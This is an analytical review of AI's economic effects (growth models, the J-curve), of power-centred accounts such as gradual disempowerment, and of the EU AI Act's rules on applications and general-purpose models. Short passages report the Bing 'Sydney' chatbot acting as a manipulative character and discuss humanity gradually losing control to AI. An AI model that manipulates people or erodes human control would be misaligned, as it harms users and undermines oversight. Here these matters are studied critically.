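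Jones and Tonetti also use the model to calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, and had only improved the machines they used for the old ones, 87 percent of later productivity growth would not have happened. Better machines matter mostly because people keep finding more tasks for them. The 87 percent figure is less reliable than it looks, because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list tasks and estimate when machines took them over. In their main calculation, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT's automation rates were twice the true ones, that minimum would fall to 0.1.

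They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth speeds up very slowly, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but in a model it means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

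*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) draws its cautious conclusion from Jones's work, but notes that Jones expects AI's capabilities to keep growing rapidly. Jones (2026) also points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that, by the same logic, damaging one link can be enough to break a chain, so a single AI-assisted attack on the financial system could do great harm.

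### When machines can do every task

With an elasticity of 0.3, making 95 percent of the economy's tasks free would raise output by a factor of at most 3.6. Automating the last 5 percent as well would remove this weak-link ceiling, because the economy would no longer depend on the number of people.

Jones and Tonetti's figures show why growth would then take off. They assume that an economy owns capital worth two and a half years of output, invests a fifth of its output each year, and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear. Investment therefore adds 8 percent to capital each year and wear removes 5 percent, so capital grows by 3 percent. Normally, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because there are too few people to work with them. If machines can do everything, each added machine raises output by as much as the last, and part of that output is invested in more machines. Better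 machines also speed up growth. If a machine produces twice as much, the economy grows by 11 percent a year, and if it produces four times as much, by 27 percent.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models this process in much more detail, using three connected parts. In the first, spending on chips and research increases the supply of computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. In the second, that computing power determines how many tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. The third calculates output, part of which is reinvested in AI. In *GATE review*, Golub identifies the crucial step as turning labour into something people can accumulate by investing, as they do with machines.

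Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that economic growth in the GATE model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth passes 30 percent a year, the usual definition of explosive growth, once AI has automated between 50 and 70 percent of tasks.

GATE produces this result even though it includes weak links, with an elasticity of about 0.6. The weak-link formula limits how far output can rise but doesn't determine how fast. At GATE's elasticity, making 30 percent of the economy free would raise output by at most about 70 percent. If that took three years, the economy would grow by roughly 20 percent a year during that time. If it took thirty, growth would rise by less than two percentage points, and many people would barely notice. GATE's dramatic results come largely from how quickly automation happens in the model.

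Potlogea and Ho call the model's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. To make the forecast more cautious, they assumed that investors are unsure what AI will achieve, that AI companies capture only part of the benefits of their research, and that displaced workers never find other tasks. The model's growth rate still reached 12 percent a year once AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

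GATE recommends investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the size of OpenAI's Stargate project and far more than the world is investing. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little, but they accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. The second explanation seems more likely. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that the model lets AI without a body replace people in every task, although in practice much of the work would need robots. GATE also leaves out the time organisations need to adopt a technology. *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that because the model omits legal, regulatory and social obstacles, it cannot be used to answer the most useful question, which is what to expect if there is no takeoff.

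Full automation would also reverse any rise in wages. As long as some essential tasks need people, workers become scarcer relative to machines, and their pay can rise even as the number of those tasks shrinks. Once machines can do everything, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than the equivalent machine costs. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages first rise and then fall. If full automation takes 20 years in this model, growth rises to about 18 percent a year, and wages collapse when labour is no longer scarce. Workers in such an economy could see their pay rise for years and wrongly conclude that automation would benefit them in the long run.

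### Gains that the statistics miss

Economists could also misjudge AI because its costs appear in official statistics before its benefits. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first falls and then rises. A company's work to reorganise around a new technology is an investment, but national accounts mostly do not record it as one because the company is not buying equipment.

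Suppose a company has 100 employees and $10 million in yearly sales. One year it assigns ten of them to rebuild its procedures around AI, and sales fall to $9 million. Because the number of employees hasn't changed, measured productivity falls by 10 percent, even though the ten have built something valuable. The next year everyone returns to their usual work, and the new procedures lift sales to $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 22 percent, which overstates the improvement, since the company sells only 10 percent more than it did at the start.

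Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the hidden investment from the stock market, where investors value companies that use a lot of software at far more than the price of their equipment. After correcting for investments connected with computers and software, they found that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures showed. The method assumes that investors were right about what these companies had built, but a high share price can also reflect monopoly profits or investors' enthusiasm.

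When factories switched to electricity, the gains came late. In the J-curve, part of the gain comes earlier but isn't counted. Both can happen at once, and weak productivity figures alone cannot distinguish them from a third possibility, that the technology isn't very useful. Anyone who attributes weak figures to hidden investment should therefore be able to show evidence of it, such as the hours staff spend on reorganisation. The J-curve also doesn't counter Acemoglu's forecast, which is about how much AI will actually save, not how well statisticians measure it.

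### Why shared mathematics gives different forecasts

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* puts forecasts from Acemoglu to Epoch AI on a single baseline. Some describe a world much like today's, and others the transformation of civilisation. Economists do not divide neatly into two schools, since Charles Jones co-wrote both the simulation in which AI adds 13 percent to incomes by 2060 and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, where output in the most extreme scenario is 32 percent higher by 2030. Compared with a world without AI, pay in that scenario is 11.5 percent lower in office and professional work and 34 percent higher in all other work. Nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed. The two results are compatible because the paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. They differ because they assume AI spreads through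 the economy at different speeds.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to weak links, which economists take much more seriously than AI researchers do. The choice of elasticity matters a great deal once automation is nearly complete. If 95 percent of the economy became free, output could grow by a factor of at most 3.6 with Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, 20 with the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use, and almost 90 with GATE's 0.6. All three elasticities are reasonable readings of the evidence, which comes from economies that were much less automated.

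For the next few years, the elasticity matters less than the speed of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, whether the last few tasks ever become automatable makes almost no visible difference for 75 years. Economists who calibrate their models to past automation, which was slow, project slow change, while AI researchers, who calibrate to the growth of computing power, project fast change. Korinek and colleagues also find that AI's contribution to research adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, but they call this a likely lower bound, and their estimate leaves out much of the feedback that Forethought studies.

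Measuring how spending on a task changes when AI makes it cheaper could narrow the dispute over weak links. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, spending on the cheaper task should fall as a share of the economy. Translation and routine programming would be good test cases. If businesses responded to cheaper programming by spending a larger share of their money on it, the elasticity of substitution for that work would be above 1, and the low ceilings would not apply to it.

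The models include less detail about how people would react. *GATE* assumes a benevolent planner who invests on behalf of a single typical consumer, so it has no elections, strikes or lobbying. Korinek and colleagues include unemployment but leave out politics, financial crises and catastrophic risks. In their model, an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. The economist also picks the rate at which new tasks appear, although in practice companies choose whether to build tools that replace workers or tools that help them. Acemoglu thinks governments should influence that choice. *Agglomerations* questions whether they can, since an official would have to predict how a tool affects jobs in other industries and what later inventions it might lead to. It argues instead for helping displaced workers, which would be useful whether or not AI is disruptive.

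Politics and social norms can decide which of the models applies. Jones and Tonetti list work that people will probably do for decades, including running a kindergarten class, comforting a patient with dementia and playing professional sport. Robots may eventually be able to do the first two, but sport will stay human only because spectators want it to. Similarly, a law could require a human judge in every courtroom, however well a machine could decide cases. Such a law would deliberately preserve a weak link, which would hold back growth but also keep some people's wages from depending on the price of a machine.

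## Accounts that centre on power and institutions

The institutional account focuses on struggles over power, which economic models mostly leave out. It holds that AI changes society by changing who can do what to whom, and that the outcome depends on how well the losers can resist. For example, a law that requires a human judge in every courtroom lasts only as long as somebody has the power to keep it in force. Chesterman's complaint that Maas neglects the companies behind AI comes from the same concern with power. Proponents of the account disagree about whose power will grow and whether anyone could reverse the change later.

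### Uneven advantage

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Social Change* presents the most general of these accounts, in which a scientific breakthrough leads to new products that some organisations and individuals adopt. The adopters gain unequally, so some get better at pursuing their goals than those they compete or bargain with. Power then shifts within and between organisations. Whether the shift spreads further depends on how governments respond, what the public will accept, and material and institutional limits.

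Most of the theory rests on the idea of relative advantage. Suppose a health insurer receives $100 million a year in claims from small clinics and another $100 million from large hospitals, and refuses to pay 10 percent of each. The insurer then adopts AI that finds more grounds for refusal. The hospitals buy AI that writes appeals, but the clinics can't afford it. The insurer ends up refusing 15 percent of the clinics' claims and only 5 percent of the hospitals'. It still pays out $180 million in total, so the shift doesn't appear in national figures on health spending. But the clinics have lost more than 5 percent of their income from the insurer, and some may close.

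In this way AI can have large local effects while society as a whole hardly changes. The article uses this point against both enthusiasts who expect a general transformation and sceptics who dismiss AI as hype. A sceptic who looked only at total spending would miss what happened to the clinics, while an enthusiast might overlook how easily the effects could stop there, for instance if a regulator required a doctor to review every refusal.

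The chain is consistent with almost any outcome, from a transformed society to an unchanged one, because each step may or may not lead to the next. It becomes testable once someone predicts who will gain and who will lose. If clinics with the appeals software lost as much as clinics without it, unequal adoption could not explain the losses. Some effects may also occur without following the chain. A companion chatbot, for example, could change friendships without giving anyone power over anyone else.

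Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, looks for power much earlier in the process. Finance pays for infrastructure such as data centres, infrastructure makes new capabilities possible, and capabilities may or may not raise productivity. Whoever controls the money, chips and cloud services can set the terms for everybody else. A country outside the leading group, such as Spain or Chile, could therefore use AI widely but control very little of what it depends on. The clinics would be in a similar position if they bought the software, since its maker could raise the price. Herrera describes these propositions as conceptual and leaves testing them to later research.

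### AI as a social technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) counts bureaucracy as a technology, though Bennett Moses left it out of her definition. The paper argues for comparing language models to markets, bureaucracies and elections, which all help large numbers of people coordinate by simplifying a world too complex for anyone to grasp.

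A price summarises information about harvests, shipping and other people's tastes, so a shopper can buy coffee without knowing any of it. An election result summarises millions of opinions, and a category on a government form summarises a household. A language model similarly summarises an enormous body of text, and it can also rearrange what it has summarised. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants.

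Every summary leaves something out, and the omissions can do damage. Before 2008, central banks set policy using a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where a financial crisis was building. Prices also omit the harm from carbon emissions unless a government taxes those emissions.

Simplifications also help some people and hurt others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators could mix good grain into poor until the mixture barely reached a higher grade, and keep the difference in price. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked purely technical.

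Language models also have omissions. They are most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. On this view, society changes when the new summaries replace, correct or reinforce the old ones. The result also depends on who organises. Editors, libel laws and peer review tempered the effects of print, and deposit insurance did the same for banking, but Farrell and colleagues stress that people inside and outside these industries had to work for a long time to establish such safeguards.

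The weakest part of the argument is the claim that language models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them larger won't change this. Since then, AI agents have put an app through Apple's review process and carried out safety research from start to finish. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that comparisons with older technologies mislead policymakers, because some advanced AI systems are no longer just instruments of existing institutions but have become centres of power themselves. The argument about omissions still holds, because a system that acts as an agent can also summarise badly.

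### A government office with AI in it

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, consider what governments could do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. They describe a possible agency made up of a single AI system that copies itself as needed and does all the work quickly and without emotion. They also suggest that AGI could carry a legislature's wishes to its agencies more reliably than human officials do.

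This picture looks less convincing if AI and bureaucracy are two imperfect ways of simplifying the world. Agencies often have to choose between goals that nobody can measure on the same scale. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration, an American jobs programme, was supposed to stimulate the economy and give the unemployed immediate help, but the best project for one goal could be a poor choice for the other. An AI system can maximise a weighted sum of the two, but somebody still has to choose the weights, which is the original political problem.

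Officials also adapt to whatever their superiors use to watch them. Leaders in China have judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, and the officials have found ways to improve the figures. If the central government had a language model read local reports instead, officials would start writing them to suit the model. It is hard to predict whether the central government or the provinces would gain.

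Unusual cases are another difficulty. A clerk who meets a family that fits none of the categories can reconsider what the rule is for, whereas software trained on past decisions may put the family in the nearest category with high confidence. The same problem affects public consultations. A language model can sort a hundred thousand comments by theme but may miss the one letter about a problem nobody else had noticed, even though that letter could be the most useful.

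AI should do better at removing some kinds of friction. The branches of the American armed forces use different terms for similar things, and the Defense Department has a programme to standardise definitions. Language models translate well between these vocabularies. But some differences in wording reflect real differences in how the branches operate, and a fluent translation could hide those differences until an operation went wrong.

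Bullock and colleagues use a tax example to show how a simplification can determine who bears a burden. The US Internal Revenue Service audits many people who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for old rule-based software to select. These audits disproportionately burden Black single mothers. Bullock and colleagues think more capable AI could take people's circumstances into account and handle the complicated returns of the rich. That would shift power considerably, but only if the agency acted on the AI's findings. They also cite a field evaluation in which a model flagged firms as fraudulent and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still responded slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up.

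The social-technology account predicts very little. Farrell and colleagues leave open whether language models will make culture more uniform or more varied, and whether the effects will be as great as those of print. But the account would be wrong if AI had the same effects in whatever institution adopted it. Suppose two tax agencies used the same model and only one let people appeal to a human official. On this account, the agencies should make different mistakes and harm different people. If their results were nearly identical, the technology would seem to matter more than the institution around it.

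### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts with the question of why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions cannot function without people's work and cooperation. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

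A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has good reason to educate them and help them prosper. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, both constraints would weaken. The closest precedents are rentier states, which depend on income from oil or similar sources. They tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing everybody else.

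The argument about the economy is similar. Companies make what people want mainly because people have wages to spend. If labour's share of income fell towards zero, a growing share of production might serve AI-run businesses, which buy computing power rather than consumer goods. People could still be richer than today while losing their influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because machines use these resources more profitably.

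They extend the argument to culture. Harmful ideas have always needed human followers, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves. The best example so far, a small one, began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

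This process can occur even if no AI system seeks power. Each company or ministry that hands a decision to AI may have a sensible reason, and those that refuse may fall behind, as Dafoe expects under competition. Attempts to fix one institution can also weaken another. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income to replace lost wages. Citizens would then depend on the government for income when it no longer depended on them.

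*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a more specific route to disempowerment. When AI allocates public resources according to what attracts attention, human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so institutions cut it back. Officials lose the skill of deliberating, and eventually nobody can challenge the system's decisions. The early steps are plausible, but the last one doesn't follow, because people can usually relearn a lost skill if somebody still has the authority to let them try.

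*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) better identifies when dependence on AI becomes an existential danger, which is when people permanently lose the means to revise the arrangement. Dependence alone need not disempower anyone. A hospital that can't run without AI is dependent, but it is disempowered only if its managers, its patients and the legislature can no longer change how the AI works or replace it.

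### Votes, laws and shares

The obvious objection is that people would still be able to vote, pass laws and own capital, whether or not anyone needed their labour.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections could continue but mean less. Politicians might depend on AI to advise them, draft legislation and even explain the law, and a government with automated surveillance could stop protests before they grew. This is possible, but the evidence comes largely from the comparison with oil states, which has exceptions. Norway discovered large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a democracy. Its institutions were already strong, which suggests that institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. Pensioners are another possible counterexample, since they do little paid work but governments court them because they vote. Neither example settles what would happen if hardly anyone's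 work were needed, a situation no country has faced. Norway still taxes its workers, and pensioners have children and grandchildren with jobs.

Legislatures could require human decisions in important matters, restrict what AI systems may own, or tax the revenue from AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose such measures but expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule prevents, the harder companies will try to get around it, and countries without the rule may grow faster. These problems are serious for rules about factories or weapons, but much less so for rules about family courts, schools and elections, where a country loses little by being slower than its neighbours.

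On ownership, Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge, who points out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting it in a strong position. If a landowner's wealth grows by 3 percent a year while the country's total wealth grows by 20 percent, after twenty years she is 80 percent richer, but her share of the total has fallen by about 95 percent. She would keep her share if she instead owned a small part of every company, including the AI companies, and reinvested the returns. So the example is a warning to people who own the wrong assets, and most people have few assets of any kind. A public fund could hold shares on everyone's behalf, but citizens would then depend on whoever controlled the fund.

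These answers make the theory more plausible but also harder to refute. Regular elections do not count against it, and neither does prosperity, because Kulveit and colleagues expect that growth could mask the loss of influence. Strong evidence against it would be a country that drew most of its revenue from AI companies for several decades and still had governments that voters could remove, protests that changed policy and courts that ruled against the state. But if the theory is right, people who wait to see whether such a country emerges will find out too late to act. Comparing local governments could give an earlier hint. Some may soon get much of their income from data centres, and researchers could check whether they respond less to residents' complaints than similar governments that rely on residents' taxes.

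### A state that is too strong or too weak

Bullock and colleagues worry about the balance between the state and the rest of society. They use an idea from Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor where the state is strong enough to keep order and provide services, and society is strong enough to restrain it. Outside the corridor, the state is either despotic or largely absent.

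Technology has shifted this balance before. Industrial work made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress, which, according to research they cite, made democracy more likely. Democratic governments adapted with social insurance and collective bargaining. If workers gained political strength because factories needed them, automation could reduce that strength, so this history also lends some support to Kulveit and colleagues.

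AI could make the state too strong by making surveillance cheap. Governments can regulate only what they can observe, and many laws are tolerable because nobody enforces them completely. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall its driver-assistance software because it rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The software had learned this from human drivers, who do it constantly and rarely get a ticket. A government that could see every offence might punish them all, or might find that the law needed changing.

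The state could also become too weak. Criminals and companies could use AI to invent false identities and build financial structures that no inspector understands. Billions of AI agents could act for their owners faster than any agency could follow. Bullock and colleagues expect a kind of arms race between those who want to make society easier to observe and those who want to hide. Digital payments have already exposed much of the cash economy to tax authorities, and cryptocurrencies then opened new ways to launder money.

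Bullock and colleagues argue that AI could make the state either stronger or weaker, and they suggest what might determine which happens. The state risks losing authority if AI spreads faster among individuals and private groups than among government agencies. This claim is testable, and it would be wrong if agencies fell far behind criminals and companies in using AI but the authorities still collected taxes and solved crimes as well as before. The theory handles mixed cases less well. A government could easily become better at catching ordinary drivers who break traffic laws and worse at catching skilled fraudsters, and averaging the two would hide both changes.

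To help societies stay in the corridor, Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy technology, agencies in which people oversee AI, and small experiments with new forms of democracy. One idea is a "digital twin", an AI that learns a citizen's views and represents them when the citizen has no time. They think using a twin that is right 99 percent of the time would be reasonable. But a 1 percent error rate among 50 million voters means 500,000 wrong votes, which could decide a close election if they all favoured the same side.

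### Mechanism, timing and measurement

| Account | How power changes | Timing | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Social Change* | Some adopters gain an advantage over others | No dates, and any step may stall | Gains and losses among adopters and the people they deal with |
| Farrell and colleagues | New simplifications meet old ones | No dates | Which cases a system gets wrong, and who benefits |
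| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people's work and consent | Gradual, with no dates | AI's share of output, of major decisions and of popular culture |
| Bullock and colleagues | AI strengthens either the state or those who evade it | AI close to AGI within about a decade | How quickly agencies and private groups adopt AI |

All four accounts are weakest on timing. Even Bullock and colleagues forecast only what AI will be able to do, not how soon governments will change. The most definite dates come from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote. In 2024 he estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI in a way that led to extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040. This was a personal estimate, and the theory depends little on the date.

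Measurement is more promising, although some of the proposed indicators are poor. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand it, but laws were complicated long before AI. Their proposal to count how much widely consumed culture comes from AI is better, because it measures what people watch and hear. Counting uploads instead would greatly exaggerate the change, as it would with the AI songs on Deezer.

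The theories also draw attention to different facts about the same event. Suppose a police force replaces half its officers with AI. Someone who thinks in terms of relative advantage would ask which groups now find it easier or harder to get the police to act. Farrell and colleagues would ask what the system fails to notice. Kulveit and colleagues would ask whether enough officers remain to refuse an unlawful order, and Bullock and colleagues would ask whether criminals have adopted AI faster than the police.

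The accounts disagree most sharply about whether groups that lose power can recover. In the causal chain, a government response can stop a shift of power from spreading, as when a regulator helps the clinics. Kulveit and colleagues, however, expect governments to have less incentive to help people as AI spreads. Researchers could study this by following groups that lose out to AI, such as tenants or small suppliers, and recording how long each takes to win a protective rule. If groups kept winning such rules as quickly in places that depended heavily on AI for revenue and administration, the case for gradual disempowerment would be considerably weaker.

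## Regulating AI by its applications

Supporters of application-based regulation want lawmakers to set rules for each use of AI rather than for the underlying technology. A government can regulate a hiring program, for example, without deciding whether AI will double economic growth or weaken democracy. It needs to know what counts as a wrongful rejection, and most countries settled that long before such programs existed.

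### The case for regulating uses

The same language model can suggest a recipe, mark an exam or advise a nurse on a dose. The harm a mistake does, from a spoiled dinner to a death, depends on where the model is used, so an inspector cannot predict it by looking only at the model. Preventing the failures of Epic's sepsis tool, for example, required looking at the hospitals that used it.

Regulators in each field also know things that a general AI agency would have to learn. An aviation inspector knows how pilots come to rely too heavily on an autopilot, and a bank supervisor knows how lenders disguise bad loans. In 2026 the European Union moved AI in industrial machinery out of the main rules of its AI Act and into its machinery law. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), justifies the change by the specific nature of the sector and the overlap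 between the two sets of rules.

Existing law covers much of what people do with AI. Herbosch's *Beyond the False Dichotomy* examines accidents and discrimination. After an accident, an American court may apply the Learned Hand test, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the probability of harm multiplied by its size. If a clinic's AI scheduler has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an injury worth $2 million, the expected harm is $2,000 a year. The clinic would be careless to skip a yearly check that costs $500 and removes the danger, but it could reasonably skip one that costs $5,000. A court can apply this test without defining AI or predicting how it will develop.

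Discrimination law works in a similar way. If a hiring program turns down more women than men, a European employer generally has to show that using it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate goal, such as finding the best candidate. Saving money is not a good enough reason.

Herbosch also identifies two weaknesses. Victims often can't prove what an opaque system did, and developers can face contradictory demands. Suppose 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women score above a hiring program's cut-off. With a single cut-off, women get proportionally fewer jobs. If the employer lowers it for women, a man and a woman with the same score can get different treatment. Courts have little experience deciding which unfairness matters more when a program makes the choice. Herbosch therefore favours narrow duties that help existing law work, such as keeping records. Illinois, for example, requires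 employers to disclose their use of AI to applicants, so that applicants know there is something to challenge.

### The EU's list of uses

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to regulate AI by its uses. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, with duties that rise with the risk of the use. The Commission's *AI Act* describes the current risk categories. The Act bans a few practices outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk uses are legal but carry many duties. They include sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and helping a robot perform surgery. Chatbots and deepfakes carry a lighter duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. Most other systems carry no new duties.

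A use can count as high-risk if the AI is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, such as a medical device, or if its purpose falls within a listed area, such as education, employment, policing or migration. A company that sells CV-sorting software would fall under employment, so it would have to assess the risks, check its training data for bias, keep records, arrange for human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and security. In most listed areas, companies can certify their own compliance. The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks that do not influence the decision, so software that only converts CVs to a common format could avoid these duties.

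EU lawmakers call this approach technology neutrality, because it regulates what people do with a technology without singling out a particular technique. The EU adopted the principle for telecommunications in 2002. The Commission hoped it would also keep the AI Act from going out of date, since a rule about hiring applies to whatever software employers use.

### Models without a purpose

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the Commission's proposal. The proposal sorted systems by intended purpose, but a large language model has no particular purpose, and its developer can't know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to sort CVs. Putting every duty on the customer would make a small recruitment firm responsible for a model it could not inspect, while putting them all on the developer would require OpenAI to meet the requirements for schools, courts and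 hospitals at once.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy at first opposed strict rules for the most powerful models, arguing that the Act was supposed to regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself. The final law, published in July 2024, sets two levels of obligations for these models. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

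Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model counts as one of the most advanced if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 317 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would need about twelve days.

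The rule uses the number of operations as a proxy for what a model can do, and what it can do as a proxy for the harm it might cause across society. Either proxy can be wrong. The official explanation of the rule, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, calls computation only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says the Commission should adjust the threshold as algorithms improve. If the efficiency of AI software doubles every six months, as Forethought estimates, then three years later a developer could match a model at the threshold with about one sixty-fourth of the computation. The threshold can also overestimate risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider above the threshold can try to show that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic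 risk.

The link between capability and harm depends on a view of social change that the law does not state. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission expects the group of models to change over time with the state of the art and with "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models". On this view, a capability becomes less dangerous as people get used to it and improve their defences. A model that imitates voices might leave the group once banks stopped accepting a voice as proof of identity. This view is plausible and resembles Kapoor and Narayanan's argument for resilience. But the Commission does not explain how to measure adaptation, so officials would have to rely on their own judgement.

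The three governments were right that the chapter departs from technology neutrality. Yet a study of nine policy documents about the Act found that this departure made the law more durable. Without the chapter, the Act would have been badly outdated from the start, because its rules for particular uses would have missed systems that people can use for almost anything. The study examined the law's text and the arguments over it, so it is evidence about what the law can cover, not how well it works. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation, which makes the law more flexible but weakens democratic control.

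### The rules in force in December 2026

The EU planned to phase the Act in by August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus changed the schedule. Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus in June 2026, and it took effect in late July, days before most of the rules for high-risk uses were due to apply.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The original eight bans |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, at first without fines |
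| August 2026 | Disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes, and enforcement of the model rules |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material |
| December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

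As a result, the rules for high-risk uses, which were the core of the original proposal, still do not apply, although the rules for models, which were added later, are in force. The delay is mainly administrative. Companies need technical standards that turn a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" into something they can test. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) records that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these in 2023, and that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one standard by October 2026. Member states were also slow to set up authorities. Only eight had told the Commission whom to contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai.

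This delay suggests a practical drawback of regulating uses, which requires standards for many kinds of system and inspectors in 27 countries. A single office in Brussels, by contrast, can supervise the handful of companies that build the most advanced models. The Commission could also use a voluntary code of practice for those companies when it had no standards.

An easier start does not guarantee good supervision. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before these powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from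 the AI Office's first requests for information*). It is too early to tell whether the model rules have prevented any harm.

Critics disagree about what the postponement achieved. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly bought time. People who want stricter rules have a different reason to worry. Under the Omnibus, a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The extra sixteen months for hiring software therefore give companies more time to launch products that the rules will not fully cover.

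### The theory inside the list

Regulating AI by its applications can depend on a theory of how AI changes society, although the approach is supposed to work without one. A legislature that lists dangerous uses in advance has to guess where harm will occur. A court does not need such a theory, because it decides a case after somebody has suffered harm.

The EU's list of high-risk uses rests on a fairly definite guess, which amounts to a theory even though nobody wrote it down as one. The guess is that AI changes people's lives when an institution uses it to decide something about them, such as whether they get a job, a loan, a university place or a visa. The guess is also that such decisions happen in a known set of areas, and that new uses appear slowly enough for lawmakers to add them. Serious and widespread harm outside those areas would be evidence against it.

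The theory was reasonable in 2021, when much of the controversy was about software that scored people, and it still describes hiring and credit well. But general-purpose models did not fit it, and lawmakers had to add a chapter for them before the Act passed. The ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, is another correction. The Omnibus justifies this ban by the "deployment and widespread use" of AI that makes such material, so lawmakers acted only after the harm had spread.

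The same ban also shows that a rule about uses can be precise. Developers may still build systems that generate realistic images. The ban applies to providers that sell a system for making the forbidden material, or whose system foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. It also covers anyone who uses AI to make such images, whatever the software was for. A ban on image generators would have stopped the abuse, but also much harmless work.

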